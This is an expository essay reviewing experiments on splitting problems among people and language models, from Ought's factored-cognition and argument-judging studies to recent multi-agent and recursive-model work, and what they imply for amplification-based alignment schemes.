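The failures are also hard to interpret. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018) warns that some players couldn't have solved these problems alone with any amount of time, and that most needed several turns to learn how to set up the work for the next person. Nobody rigorously compared the results with those of the same people working alone. A relay also arranges workers in a chain rather than in a tree, as HCH does.

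### Reading questions in a tree

Ought built a second program, Mosaic, for experiments with trees. Someone using Mosaic sees one question, sends sub-questions to other people and combines their answers. In late 2018, groups of seven to ten people from organisations such as OpenAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute met online for seven one-hour sessions. In six of them, they worked on reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test, usually with 90 seconds for each piece.

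A person working alone takes five to ten minutes to answer one of these questions, but the groups needed at least one to two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought was still confident that the participants could learn to answer such questions reliably with more practice and time. It cautiously described factored cognition as neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard.

The sessions mainly improved the method. The 90-second limit made people frantic, so Ought became more interested in limiting how much each person could read and write, for instance to 400 characters. It also added "oracles", people with full information and unlimited time, who answered the sub-questions that a group could obviously have split further. This let the other participants work on the questions where splitting might fail.

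### Judging experts' answers

In March 2019, Ought stopped asking groups to produce answers and started asking them to judge answers from experts. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains that any interesting question had required an extremely large tree of subquestions, and that experts can often answer such questions without one. Judging an answer can also be much easier than producing it, just as checking a completed Sudoku is easier than solving one.

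Another reason concerned machine learning. An imitator that can't copy its demonstrators exactly will depart from them somewhere, and the demonstrations don't show which departures do harm. Judgements of which answers are better or worse do show this, so a developer can use them as a reward. Training on that reward goes beyond imitation, but the scheme still works only if people can split the judging into small pieces.

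The new experiments worked as follows:

1. A judge gets a question about a text, such as what a critic thinks of an album, but can read no more than 650 characters in total.
2. Two experts read the whole text. One gives an honest answer, and the other tries to make the judge accept a wrong one.
3. The judge can ask the experts up to six questions. The experts may mislead the judge, but they can't misquote the text.
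4. Each of those questions goes to a new judge, who also hears an honest answer and a dishonest one and has to choose between them in the same way.
5. The process ends when the judges at the bottom choose without asking anything further.

By October 2019, Ought had not shown that judges could reliably pick the honest answer. Its researchers had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but participants mostly found tricks that suited album reviews and the rules of the game. They also made careless mistakes, so Ought planned to give each piece to several people and take a vote.

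The trees remained too large as well. In an extreme case, 22 people worked on 42 sub-questions in 195 assignments over more than two months, and the first judge still had no answer. Ought then tried a version in which the two experts agreed to explore only one branch and conceded the rest. If every judge asked six questions and the tree had five levels below the original question, people would have to settle 9,331 questions in the full version but only six along a single branch. However, the result of the shorter version depends on the experts choosing a branch that exposes the dishonest answer.

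### Arguments about film reviews

The last study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) by William Saunders and colleagues at Ought, gave clearer results because it used small trees with a fixed shape. For each of 51 film reviews by Roger Ebert, an expert read the review and made a claim about it that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true, or at least 90 per cent likely to be false. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations.

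The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. Another expert added quotes from the review as rebuttals. The researchers showed the argument to judges at three depths:

- At depth 0, a judge saw only the claim.
- At depth 1, a judge saw the claim, up to 200 characters of supporting quotes and up to 200 characters of rebuttals.
- At depth 2, some judges saw the main claim with several smaller claims and had to assume that the smaller claims were true. Others each saw one of the smaller claims with quotes for and against it.

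No judge read the whole review. At least four people judged each step included in the main analysis. The researchers combined the judges' estimates and accepted the step if the result was above a threshold. They accepted the main claim only if every step passed.

| Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| 1 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
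| 2 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51 per cent, so the quotes helped the judges. Most of the gain came at depth 1, where a single judge sees the entire argument. The step from depth 1 to depth 2, which tests splitting, added only four points, and Ought says the results don't show whether the two depths really differ. A study would need about 330 separate claims at each depth to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true rise from 65 to 75 per cent.

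These accuracies are also inflated, because the researchers chose the threshold and the way of combining estimates after seeing the data, separately for each depth. Three other settings they report for depth 2 gave accuracies of 67, 59 and 55 per cent. The best setting for depth 2 in effect rejected a claim if any judge gave any step less than about a 23 per cent chance of being true. A rule that relies so heavily on the most doubtful judge may not work on new arguments.

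The results depended on these choices because the judges disagreed widely about the same steps. They also gave most steps more than a 50 per cent chance of being true, even when the expert had made the claim up. Requiring every step to pass makes it hard to accept a sound argument. If judges accept a sound step 85 per cent of the time, they will accept a sound four-step argument only 52 per cent of the time, and longer ones even less often.

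Some errors arose because the evidence was spread across the review. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the supporting quotes, the critic called the characters "kids" and "brats", but meant immature adults. Someone who read the whole review could tell this from clues such as a mention that one character is a college graduate, but no single short quote was clear enough to outweigh the misleading ones. Similarly, a critic can spend a paragraph describing moving scenes without writing that the film is good.

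In other cases the judges overlooked a gap in the argument. One claim was that a critic was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The smaller claims established that the film was political and that the critic was glad it had spread. But the critic was pleased by the film's artistic treatment of history, not its political statement. The second expert could see the gap but couldn't point it out, because the rules allowed only quotes as rebuttals. Ought proposed letting rebuttals include explanations, and making the individual steps simpler, which would require larger trees.

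Saunders and colleagues list several more weaknesses. The experts were Ought employees who knew the purpose of the study, and they chose claims that suited an argument of depth 2. Some depth-2 judges saw more text than the depth-1 judges. Many people judged several steps of the same argument, so they may have pieced together more of it than they were meant to see, although the researchers tried to exclude affected judgements.

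### How the programme ended

The researchers meant the study as a foundation for larger ones. They hoped to show that accuracy rises with depth, and eventually to judge claims about whole collections of books. But Ought concluded these experiments at the end of 2019 and then built Elicit, which began as a tool for forecasters and became a research assistant that finds and summarises academic papers.

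Wei Dai, commenting on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), later asked what had happened and what it implied for safety schemes based on factored cognition. Nobody replied there. The researchers may have lost confidence in the approach or decided to wait for better language models. Elicit still divided questions into small steps and had language models do them, so the change of direction is weak evidence that Ought had given up on splitting problems.

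### Crowds and groups that did better

Groups of paid online workers have produced good results by each doing a small piece of a larger task, when the organiser chose a suitable task and designed the steps. In one experiment, workers wrote articles about New York City. For each article, one worker made an outline, others each contributed a fact for one section, and others turned the facts into paragraphs. Each article needed about 36 small tasks. Readers rated the quality of five such articles at an average of 4.01 out of 5, compared with 3.75 for eight articles written by workers who each worked alone and earned about as much as a whole group. One group article suffered because its outline was bad and later workers could not correct it.

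The Knowledge Accelerator took this further, using software to categorise the information that workers had collected. Carnegie Mellon University reports that the system produced articles on 11 questions for about $100 each. Evaluators rated them significantly better than competing web pages, including the top five Google results, except on travel. These are successes for people who each saw only a small part of the task. However, the task was mostly to collect and arrange facts that don't depend on one another, and the organisers had worked out in advance how to divide it.

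Groups have also done impressive work on problems that are harder to divide, but their members could see the whole problem. In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then the highest-rated chess player in the world, played a game over the internet against "the World", a team of more than 50,000 people. The team had about a day to discuss each move on a public forum and vote. Four strong young players recommended moves, and one of them, Irina Krush, organised much of the analysis.

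Kasparov won, but it took him 62 moves and four months, and he said he had never put so much effort into a game. Most of the voters would have lost to him quickly, so the team played far above the level of its typical member, helped by expert advice, the chess programs some members used and the long time allowed for each move. Everyone could see the board and read everyone else's analysis, so the game shows what shared discussion can add to a vote, but not what people can do when each works on an isolated piece.

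Ten years later the mathematician Timothy Gowers started the Polymath project, in which anyone could help to prove a theorem by commenting on a blog. The first problem was to find a simpler proof of the density Hales–Jewett theorem. According to the theorem, marking any fixed share of the cells in a version of noughts and crosses, however small the share, must complete a line if the board has enough dimensions.

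Gowers asked for short comments with partly formed ideas, and hoped that no single person would have to think very hard. Within about six weeks, 27 people had written roughly 800 mathematical comments and found a proof, which they later published under the name D. H. J. Polymath. Many of the comments came from leading mathematicians, including Terence Tao, who could read the entire discussion and return to it day after day. Nobody knows whether the group would have made progress if each person had seen only one question and a few answers.

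### How much the failures prove

The groups in Ought's experiments had little practice in splitting problems, and their trees of subproblems were small. The groups didn't reach expert level, and on the SAT questions they were much slower than one person with the whole text. This counts against the idea that intelligent people can easily split up any problem they can solve.

The failure of small early trials is much weaker evidence against very large trees. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such trees could match experts. If small trials would fail 90 per cent of the time if large trees work, and 99 per cent of the time if they don't, a failure should lower the estimate only to about 48 per cent. If the person had instead expected small trials to fail 50 per cent of the time if large trees work, the estimate should fall to about 34 per cent.

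The first set of assumptions seems more reasonable for Relay. Before anyone had played, one AI safety researcher who was fairly optimistic about large trees predicted that a problem that takes one person about five hours might need more than 1,500 players, if they solved it at all. No chain came close to that length. Critics reply that the experiments only confirmed what people learn in any office, that projects are normally split badly. The critics' evidence covers far more work than Ought's, but it comes from companies, which lack HCH's shared method and easy checking.

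Even complete success would have left open the main question, whether a tree of people can outperform its individual members. Anyone could have answered the reading questions by reading the text, so a perfect tree would only have matched one ordinary reader. An experiment that tests this needs problems that no member could solve alone.

### A more informative experiment

The hardest exercises in a university textbook would be a suitable task for participants who have never studied the subject. The answers are easy to check, and a few minutes of reading can't replace the course. Researchers could randomly assign people to work alone, in a team where everyone sees the whole problem, or in a tree where each person sees only part of it, and give each arrangement the same total number of hours. Comparing the tree with the team would separate the harm from hiding the whole problem from the ordinary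 difficulty of working together.

The participants would need weeks of practice with a common method, since Ought's results suggest that people don't discover one by playing. The researchers would also need to fix their scoring rules in advance and use trees of several sizes, perhaps with 10, 100 and 1,000 pieces. Flat accuracy as the trees grew a hundredfold would be serious evidence against the approach. If accuracy rose steadily past what individuals can do, that would be good evidence for it, at least in that subject. Varying the amount each person can read would show how much of the whole problem people need to see.

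Such a study would take a lot of labor. With 330 problems, 100 pieces per problem and ten minutes per piece, trees of that size alone would need 5,500 hours of work, more than a hundred times as much as Relay. Trees with 1,000 pieces would need 55,000 hours, or over 27 working years. Oracles could save some of this work by answering the routine sub-questions, but they might also hide failures by supplying knowledge that the people in the tree couldn't have found.

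Reusing recorded steps could save more work. Derek Elkins at Ought built a program called Affable that records what a person did with a question and repeats it when the same situation arises. After he worked through two short expressions in a simple programming language, Affable could evaluate every other expression in that language without further help. However, two people seldom ask an ordinary question in the same words, so exact repetition is rare. A language model can handle such variations and work through large trees of questions cheaply, although its successes and failures may differ from those of people.

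## Experiments in splitting problems among language models

A thousand short calls to a small language model can cost less than a dollar, so researchers can now test splitting on trees of sub-questions that would take people years to answer. Most of these experiments compare a group of models with a single model, so they can show whether splitting helps, but not whether the group outperforms the people whose writing the models learned from.

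### Books and scientific papers

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), researchers at OpenAI trained a model to summarise whole novels. The model summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the book. The researchers describe this as a form of iterated amplification with a fixed way of splitting the task, where training starts with the lowest-level summaries and moves up. People could judge a higher-level summary against the ones below it without reading the book. The researchers used these judgements as a reward, so the method went beyond imitation. The model's summaries matched the quality of human ones for only about 5 per cent of books.

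Ought's *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) split questions about scientific papers into sub-tasks for a language model. A developer began with a trivial split, compared the model's answers with reference answers, found the sub-task that had gone wrong, divided or rewrote it, and tried again. The resulting programs were more accurate than programs that split the work less. Accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent at describing the placebo in a medical trial, and from 53 to 70 per cent at judging whether participants had kept to their treatment.

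Most of the improvement came from helping the model use long documents, which models then handled poorly. A person designed nearly all the splits, with access to the correct answers. The experiment shows that a model can do more when a problem is split well, but a planner facing a new question has no reference answers for identifying badly chosen sub-questions.

### A million steps without a mistake

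Towers of Hanoi is a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves. Reasoning models that write out the whole solution usually succeed with five or six disks but fail almost every time with more. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without long reasoning, to solve the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

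Their system, MAKER, handles each move separately:

1. A fresh copy of the model receives the rules, a procedure for choosing moves, the previous move and the current position.
2. It replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. The system discards replies that are too long or in the wrong format.
4. It collects replies from further copies until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
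5. The winning position goes to the next copy.

If a reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies agree, a required lead of *k* votes produces the right move with probability

*p*^*k* / [*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*].

With one independent error per 1,000 replies, requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35 per cent chance of completing the puzzle without a mistake. A lead of three would raise that to 99.9 per cent. Voting works here only because each answer is very short. Two copies of the model that each wrote out a thousand moves would seldom produce identical lists, so voting could rarely settle on one.

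The errors were not fully independent. One move needed 18 votes because several copies of the model misread which disk was on top of a peg. Discarding suspicious replies helped, since about one in ten of the very long replies was wrong.

MAKER far outperformed a single model, but Meyerson and colleagues did not compare it with people, and a short computer program can solve the puzzle. Every copy also received the full procedure, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move had not involved it, and otherwise to make the only legal move with another disk. The copies resemble the chain of people in Hubinger's complexity proof, who each carry out one step of a machine's computation and pass on the result. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish having insights from executing a plan, and say that the puzzle tests execution.

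They also ran a small experiment in which the models had to find the split. Some copies proposed ways to divide a multiplication into two simpler problems and a rule for combining the answers, and others voted on the proposals. The system then split the parts again, to a depth of five. With enough votes, it got every product of two five-digit numbers right and about 95 per cent of six-digit ones, much better than a single call did. But many textbooks explain how to break up a long multiplication, so the models only needed to reproduce a split that people had already found.

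### Models that write their own splits

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, let a model decide how to split up a long document. They store the document as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the prompt, and the model sees only the document's length and a short extract. The model then writes code that searches the document, cuts it up, sends pieces to other copies of itself with questions, and stores the results in new variables. These variables work much like the pointers in strong HCH, because the model can pass on text it has never read.

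The table compares GPT-5 alone with three versions of this system. In all three versions, GPT-5 wrote the main code, and any sub-questions went to GPT-5-mini, a smaller model. All scores are out of 100.

| Task | GPT-5 alone | Code, no sub-questions | One level of sub-questions | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a collection of code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions over 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
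| Totals over a long list | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Matching pairs from a list | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

Splitting added little in the first two rows. The documents were often too long for GPT-5 to take in at once, and searching them with code solved most of that problem. Sub-questions made a larger difference in the last two rows, where the model had to judge the meaning of almost every line. Without helpers, it resorted to keywords. The last two rows cover only 50 and 20 tasks, so the small differences may be due to chance.

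Adding levels of sub-questions can also lower scores. Qwen3-Coder, an open model that made more programming mistakes, scored 48 on totals with one level and 32 with three, because its mistakes spread to the helpers.

Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made up of smaller problems that depend on one another. The test gives an unusually direct comparison between having to work out how to split a problem and being given the split.

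| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Model finds the split | Model gets hints about the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Overall | 38.7% | 50.6% | 65.6% |

In mathematics and computer science, the model did much worse than a single call when it had to organise the work itself, but slightly better when it had hints. Some of the gains in other subjects must come from running code, which is well suited to chess and logic puzzles. People had also built these problems from parts, so a good split was certain to exist, whereas a research question may not have one.

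Models seem to split problems better when they are shown examples. On the task of finding totals, showing GPT-5 a worked example of a split improved both its first attempt at dividing the problem and its final score, even when the example came from an unrelated task.

### One agent or several

An agent is a language model that acts in repeated steps, for example by searching the web or running a program. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams on six kinds of work, using nine models from three companies. The single agents were given more rounds so that they had about as much computation as the teams.

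| Task | One agent | Team with a coordinator | Team that discusses as equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Financial analysis divides easily, because one agent can read company filings while another follows the news. The single agent had to do these one after the other and covered less material. To make a stone wall in the Minecraft task, an agent looks up the recipe, moves the stone into place and crafts the wall. The team with a coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Messages about these needless jobs used up much of the team's budget.

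Kim and colleagues report that teams tend to help little or not at all once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. The single agent was already above that level on the planning tasks, which makes it harder to tell why teams did worse there. The structure of the work seems to matter too, since teams roughly matched the single agent on the office tasks, where it did even better than on planning. On software and system administration tasks, most teams did slightly worse than one agent, but each configuration was tested on only 20 problems.

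*Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents that operate web browsers and other programs. Teams raised the success rate from 3.7 to 33.9 per cent on price comparisons and from 14 to 34 per cent on flight searches, where several agents can visit different websites at once. Gains were smaller on tasks with more steps in sequence. Some of those gains came from retrying failed tasks, which a single agent could also do.

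### Splitting or simply more computation

A team of models usually makes many more calls than a single model, so it may score higher without any benefit from working together. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave teams and single models the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required several facts, often four. With 500 tokens, a single model averaged 39.0 per cent, a team that debated averaged 38.0 per cent, and a team that worked through planned steps in order averaged 37.6 per cent. Teams scored higher with 100 tokens, but that is too few for useful reasoning in either case.

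Tran and Kiela also give a theoretical argument. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything the single model can see, and *M* the messages that team members compute from *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, then says

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Messages can lose information about the answer but can't add any. A single model that used its whole context perfectly would therefore do at least as well as the team.

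Real models don't use long contexts perfectly, as Tran and Kiela acknowledge. The inequality also concerns information, not the work needed to use it. A large number determines its prime factors, so no message from a helper can add information about them, but helpers can still share the work of finding them. The argument therefore doesn't rule out the kind of advantage HCH is meant to have.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) contrasts this argument with MAKER's success and proposes a rule that could explain both. A fresh agent is worth using when starting with a short context prevents more errors than handing over the work causes. Suppose an agent's chance of a mistake is 0.01 per cent on its first step and rises by 0.01 percentage points with each later step, and a hand-over causes a mistake 1 per cent of the time. On a 100-step task, one agent would make about 0.51 mistakes on average,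 while two agents who did 50 steps each would make about 0.27 between them. On a ten-step task, splitting the work in half would raise the average from about 0.006 to 0.013.

Long contexts are only part of the problem. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) made copies of one model work in sequence and attribute the losses mainly to coordination overhead. They also conclude that such teams need a fairly capable model.

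Teams of models compare even less favourably with a single model that can sample repeatedly. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) collected 516 team configurations from nine studies. On average, teams scored 3.2 percentage points below a single model answering once, and 4.2 points below one that took several samples or had a matched budget. Teams had beaten a single answer in 123 comparisons, but 53 of these no longer favoured the team when the single model could also take several samples.

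One set of results in that audit, from Choi and colleagues, separates the effect of voting from that of discussion. A single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, and a vote among five answers was right 74.7 per cent of the time. When the five copies read one another's answers and debated, accuracy fell to 71.5 per cent.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how this can happen. If agents have an average accuracy of *p*, a round of discussion changes it by

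(1 − *p*) × *a* − *p* × *b*,

where *a* is the chance that a wrong agent becomes right and *b* the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. With *a* at 30 per cent and *b* at 10 per cent, discussion raises an accuracy of 60 per cent to 66 but lowers one of 90 per cent to 84. This could also help explain why teams add less when the single agent is already good.

Discussion should be most useful when each agent knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by giving copies of an open model different parts of the evidence, but they scored below chance on four-option questions after debating. The copies needed to recognise which facts mattered, pass them on and combine them, and evidently they often failed to.

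Telling copies of a model to act as different specialists doesn't give them different knowledge. In one system that *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (2026) examined, agents with expert roles scored 53.4 per cent and identical general assistants scored 54.4 per cent. The study attributes the system's advantage to extra samples, not collaboration among experts.

These results are evidence against adding agents by default. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) likewise holds that using a team needs to be justified when agents serve users. The results are weaker evidence against large trees, because most of the teams were small and many of the questions fitted easily into one model's context, where a tree has little to add.

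### Training a model on its group's answers

Every system described so far, apart from the book summariser, mainly improves performance while it is running. Imitative amplification also trains the model to reproduce the group's answers. If this training uses no outside reward, any improvement has to come from the group's own reasoning.

The simplest test uses voting. In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022), Huang and colleagues had PaLM-540B answer each question many times, kept the solutions that reached the most common answer, and trained the model on them without checking whether they were right. This training raised its accuracy with voting on school-level arithmetic problems from 74.4 to 82.1 per cent, so the model had learned something useful from its own pooled answers.

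Such gains may level off, because once a model always gives the answer that used to win the vote, another vote on the same question changes nothing. Further rounds help only if training on some questions improves the model's answers to others. Splitting problems into a tree of sub-questions leaves more room to improve, because a better model can take on larger sub-questions. This happened in Christiano and colleagues' shuffling task, which had exact rules for splitting.

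Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to split problems, using 1,000 successful examples from a much larger model. It then scored 28 per cent higher than before on the median task. The training was a single round with a stronger teacher and filtered examples, so it doesn't show that a group of models can keep improving its own members.

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on a large open model, describes alternating between reward training and distillation. The developers trained the model with rewards until progress slowed, then replaced its original training examples with the improved model's answers and trained a new version on them. They then resumed reward training on harder tasks. The reward training produced the gains, and distillation preserved them and gave the next round a better start.

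Some methods replace the outside reward with the model's own assessment of its answers. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses one in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it. An answer with a probability of 40 per cent receives a reward of −0.92 and one with 10 per cent receives −2.30, regardless of which is right. This can make a model more consistent, but it reinforces a common mistake as readily as a common correct answer. *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models* (2026) warns that such signals are often unstable and tend to drift.

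None of these experiments measures how far a tree of models could improve itself over many rounds of splitting and imitation alone.

### Why laboratories turned to verifiable rewards

Wei Dai, whose question about Ought's experiments went unanswered, later asked why AI companies were mainly using verifiable rewards to make models more capable. It seemed to him that language models, even after training on nearly all human writing, don't reason well enough for iterated amplification to improve them without limit. He suggested that the fault might lie in the models, in human reasoning, or in reasoning itself. HCH would never have worked if human reasoning was at fault, and if the problem was reasoning itself, no reasoner could become arbitrarily capable just by repeating the process.

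One person replied that developers can fix the models' deficiency, but that HCH has its own limit because reasoning can't replace missing evidence. Measuring something often takes far less effort than working it out. In chaotic systems such as the weather, small measurement errors grow until even a perfect reasoner can't make a useful long-range forecast.

This limits HCH, but it doesn't explain the companies' choice very well. They use verifiable rewards most in mathematics and programming, where the problem often contains everything needed to solve it. Rewarding correct answers to mathematics problems also gives a model no new information about the weather, but it does provide a way to reject wrong answers that the model and all its copies would accept.

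The same person pointed out that reward training already includes something like amplification, because a model works on a problem for a long time and training then teaches it to reach the solution faster. In this person's view, companies adopted part of the idea and added an outside check. Another participant replied that the model also needs a good sense of which lines of search are promising. The many checkable examples of mathematics and code online can teach a model to search about as well as people do, perhaps somewhat better, but this participant expected the approach to have limits.

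A third participant objected that a chain of models or people passes on only text and loses the intuitions that one person would keep. This objection applies to both language models and HCH, so it falls between Dai's first two explanations.

The experiments give some support to the first explanation. Hints raised GPT-5.2's score in mathematics from 5.6 to 32 per cent without changing the model, which means that much of its difficulty lay in organising the work. The experiments can't rule out a fault in human reasoning, because nobody gave the same problems and hints to groups of people.

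The companies' choice is also weaker evidence against amplification than it first appears. When a program can check an answer, rewarding correct answers is simpler than building a tree of models and relying on them to detect their mistakes. Christiano's case for amplification rests mainly on tasks that no program can check, and success with mathematics and code doesn't show which method would do better on those tasks.
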